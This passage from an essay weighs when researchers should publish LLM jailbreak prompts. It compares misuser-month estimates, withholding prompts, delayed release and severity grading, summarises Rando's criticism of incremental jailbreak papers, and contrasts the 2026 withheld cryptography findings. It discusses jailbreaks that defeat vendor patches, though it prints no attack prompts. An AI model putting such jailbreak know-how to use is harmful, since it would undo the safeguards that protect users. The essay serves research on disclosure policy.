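The table leaves out the option of telling the vendor and never publishing the prompts, which gives a total of 15 if the fix lasts and 60 if it does not. No row in the table beats this, which is expected because the sum counts only misuse and assumes publication can only add to it.

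The sum therefore omits most of the benefits of publishing, which nobody knows how to express in misuser-months. Other vendors may learn that their models have the same weakness, researchers may build a defence against the whole class of attack, and customers may move to a safer product. A vendor might also never produce the fix without the pressure of a publication date.

Some of the assumptions also favor secrecy, such as assuming that the number of secret misusers stays at five. If it starts at five and five more people find the jailbreak each month, the total under secrecy is 390 instead of 60, while the total for three months' notice with a lasting fix is 30. Many of the 200 might also have used another jailbreak if this one had never appeared, in which case publication adds fewer than 195 misusers.

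The sum also gives every misuser-month equal weight, whether the person is writing insulting poems or planning an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosure has a larger effect, good or bad, when the potential harm is greater. There can therefore be a strong case for telling people about a dangerous flaw if it has an easy, lasting fix, but there is a strong case for withholding the details if nobody can fix it.

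### Options between secrecy and full release

Authors can publish the method without the prompts. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), for example, argues that open study of attacks is necessary for better defences, but it reports only aggregate results, omits the successful prompts and tests only open-weight models. In the earlier calculation, suppose that such a description lets 20 people in all rebuild and misuse the attack, instead of 200. With three months' notice, there are then 195 misuser-months instead of 1,815 if no fix lasts. The fix needs only a 75% chance of lasting for publication to do better than secrecy.

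The advantage of withholding prompts depends on how hard they are to rebuild, and systems like *Jailbreak Foundry* are making that easier. Before publication, authors could test this by asking a current model, or a colleague outside the project, to reproduce the attack from the draft.

Access on request lets other researchers check the work without making the details public. But the authors usually decide who qualifies, and they may favour people from well-known universities, refuse a critic, or stop answering after a few years. A shared archive with published criteria would be fairer and last longer, but it would need staff.

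Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to work on a fix. If no fix lasts, a three-month delay prevents 585 misuser-months in the example (2,400 minus 1,815), and the remaining nine months of misuse happen anyway. It makes more sense to publish the finding on a fixed date and release the prompts only after tests show that the fix works, as the example team could do with company C.

A rule based on severity would treat an attack that elicits an insult differently from one that elicits help with a nerve agent. That seems plainly right, but it is hard to decide who should grade severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate it, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside tests. Authors have conflicting incentives, since a high rating makes a finding look important but may prevent them from releasing the material that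 would get the paper cited.

The public grading rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would help. If a company overruled an independent expert on appeal, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. Conferences could use the same rules to review papers, so that authors and vendors don't each invent their own scale, but they should not leave the grading to language models. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* that three models agreed fairly closely about how harmful various misuses of published research would be, but disagreed about how feasible they were.

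An attack's severity is also hard to determine in advance. A universal jailbreak is as dangerous as the most dangerous thing the model can help with, even if researchers tested it only on mild requests.

### Rando's criticism of jailbreak papers

The people making these arguments all assume that readers can learn something from an attack paper. Javier Rando, who studies the security of language models, doubts that this is true of most attack papers. In a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts, he compared jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly higher scores. In his view, too many papers show only that a small change to a known method raises the success rate by a few points. Researchers who test a model's robustness still use the original automated attack from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper rather than its marginally better successors.

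Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a major conference should break a defence that its makers claim is robust, reveal a new kind of vulnerability, or study a new setting, such as models that handle images or act as agents. A new fictional scenario for a role-playing jailbreak would not qualify. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch usually would not either, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

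*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives some support to this complaint. It claims no statistical significance for its own success rates because it did not repeat the full experiment to see how much they varied. A 5% improvement after a single run may be noise. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), itself a jailbreak paper, cites Rando's view that merely discovering a jailbreak does little for safety research. *Position* (2025) makes a broader complaint under the subtitle *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

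Rando included several replies in the same post. One was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should share the task. He agreed but thought some self-examination before starting a project would still help. Other colleagues told him that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, though he would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems.

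The third reply was that the field may be making progress, because deployed systems have become harder to break. Rando attributed most of the added difficulty to closed products with many components, which protect users but also make it harder for outsiders to learn why an attack fails. He still held that nobody had solved the problem of an attacker who tries everything, and that every system had been broken in some way.

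Rando does not discuss one reply. The outcome of the worked example depends almost entirely on whether a fix lasts. A paper showing that a slight variation defeats last month's patch may teach little about how language models work, but other researchers need exactly this evidence when deciding whether to publish their own prompts. One such result is only an anecdote, but a regular series of tests covering several vendors and many fixes would let them choose a value for p.

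If Rando is right about most of the other papers, the case for releasing their prompts is weak, because the scientific benefit is small and the risk of misuse is the same as for an important paper. A minor variation that gets past a vendor's filter may still be worth reporting to the vendor, even if it doesn't merit a paper.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) names no algorithms. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the flaws, which are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the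 public.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a National Security Agency (NSA) notice that describes the companies' reports as an effort to "responsibly disclose" the discoveries. But the joint statement sets no date for publishing the details, although coordinated disclosures normally do.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, and explained that neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards for resisting quantum computers, and then published the results. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that an independent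 group of cryptographers examined the work and found no practical break of deployed standards. The company's secrecy in December therefore seems to depend on whether existing systems are at risk.

Withholding the method is easy to defend on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. The newer post-quantum standards offer a remedy because they rest on different mathematics, but a huge number of organisations must each install them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker could use the method until migration is complete, while administrators can replace an old algorithm without knowing it.

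Withholding the algorithms' names is more questionable, since administrators could use them to decide what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the US standards institute did not say whether RSA or P-256, two common encryption technologies, were affected. He fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and breaks important systems. Naming the algorithms would also tell attackers where to look, but people guessed anyway. Soghoian describes how the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance.

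A warning without details can itself do harm, because people fill in the missing details with rumours. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that people online feared banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Secrecy was not the only cause, because rumours about AI and encryption had begun before the government's notice.

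Two days before the joint statement, Knodel argued that in some cases "responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and wished that commentators had waited for the lattice results. Waiting was reasonable in that case because publication was close and outside experts were already checking the work, but it is harder to ask commentators to wait when nobody has promised a publication date.

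Outsiders could check a jailbreak more easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, while a subtler mathematical improvement may need expert study. Testers can usually verify a jailbreak by running it, so an independent tester could confirm the example team's 60% success rate in an afternoon and say so publicly without releasing any prompts.

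The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) The US government may not accept this distinction between limiting disclosure and limiting research. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the agency told the companies to stop such work and is considering tighter restrictions. The distinction also applies to jailbreaks, since a team can withhold its prompts and still look for more and report them.

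The case for long secrecy is weaker for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because one company can block it. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like an attack on weak cryptography, because the fix depends on many people acting separately. But once organisations have replaced the weak cryptography, the attack will threaten little except old messages already intercepted and stored, whereas a working jailbreak prompt could remain useful for as long as people keep the old model.
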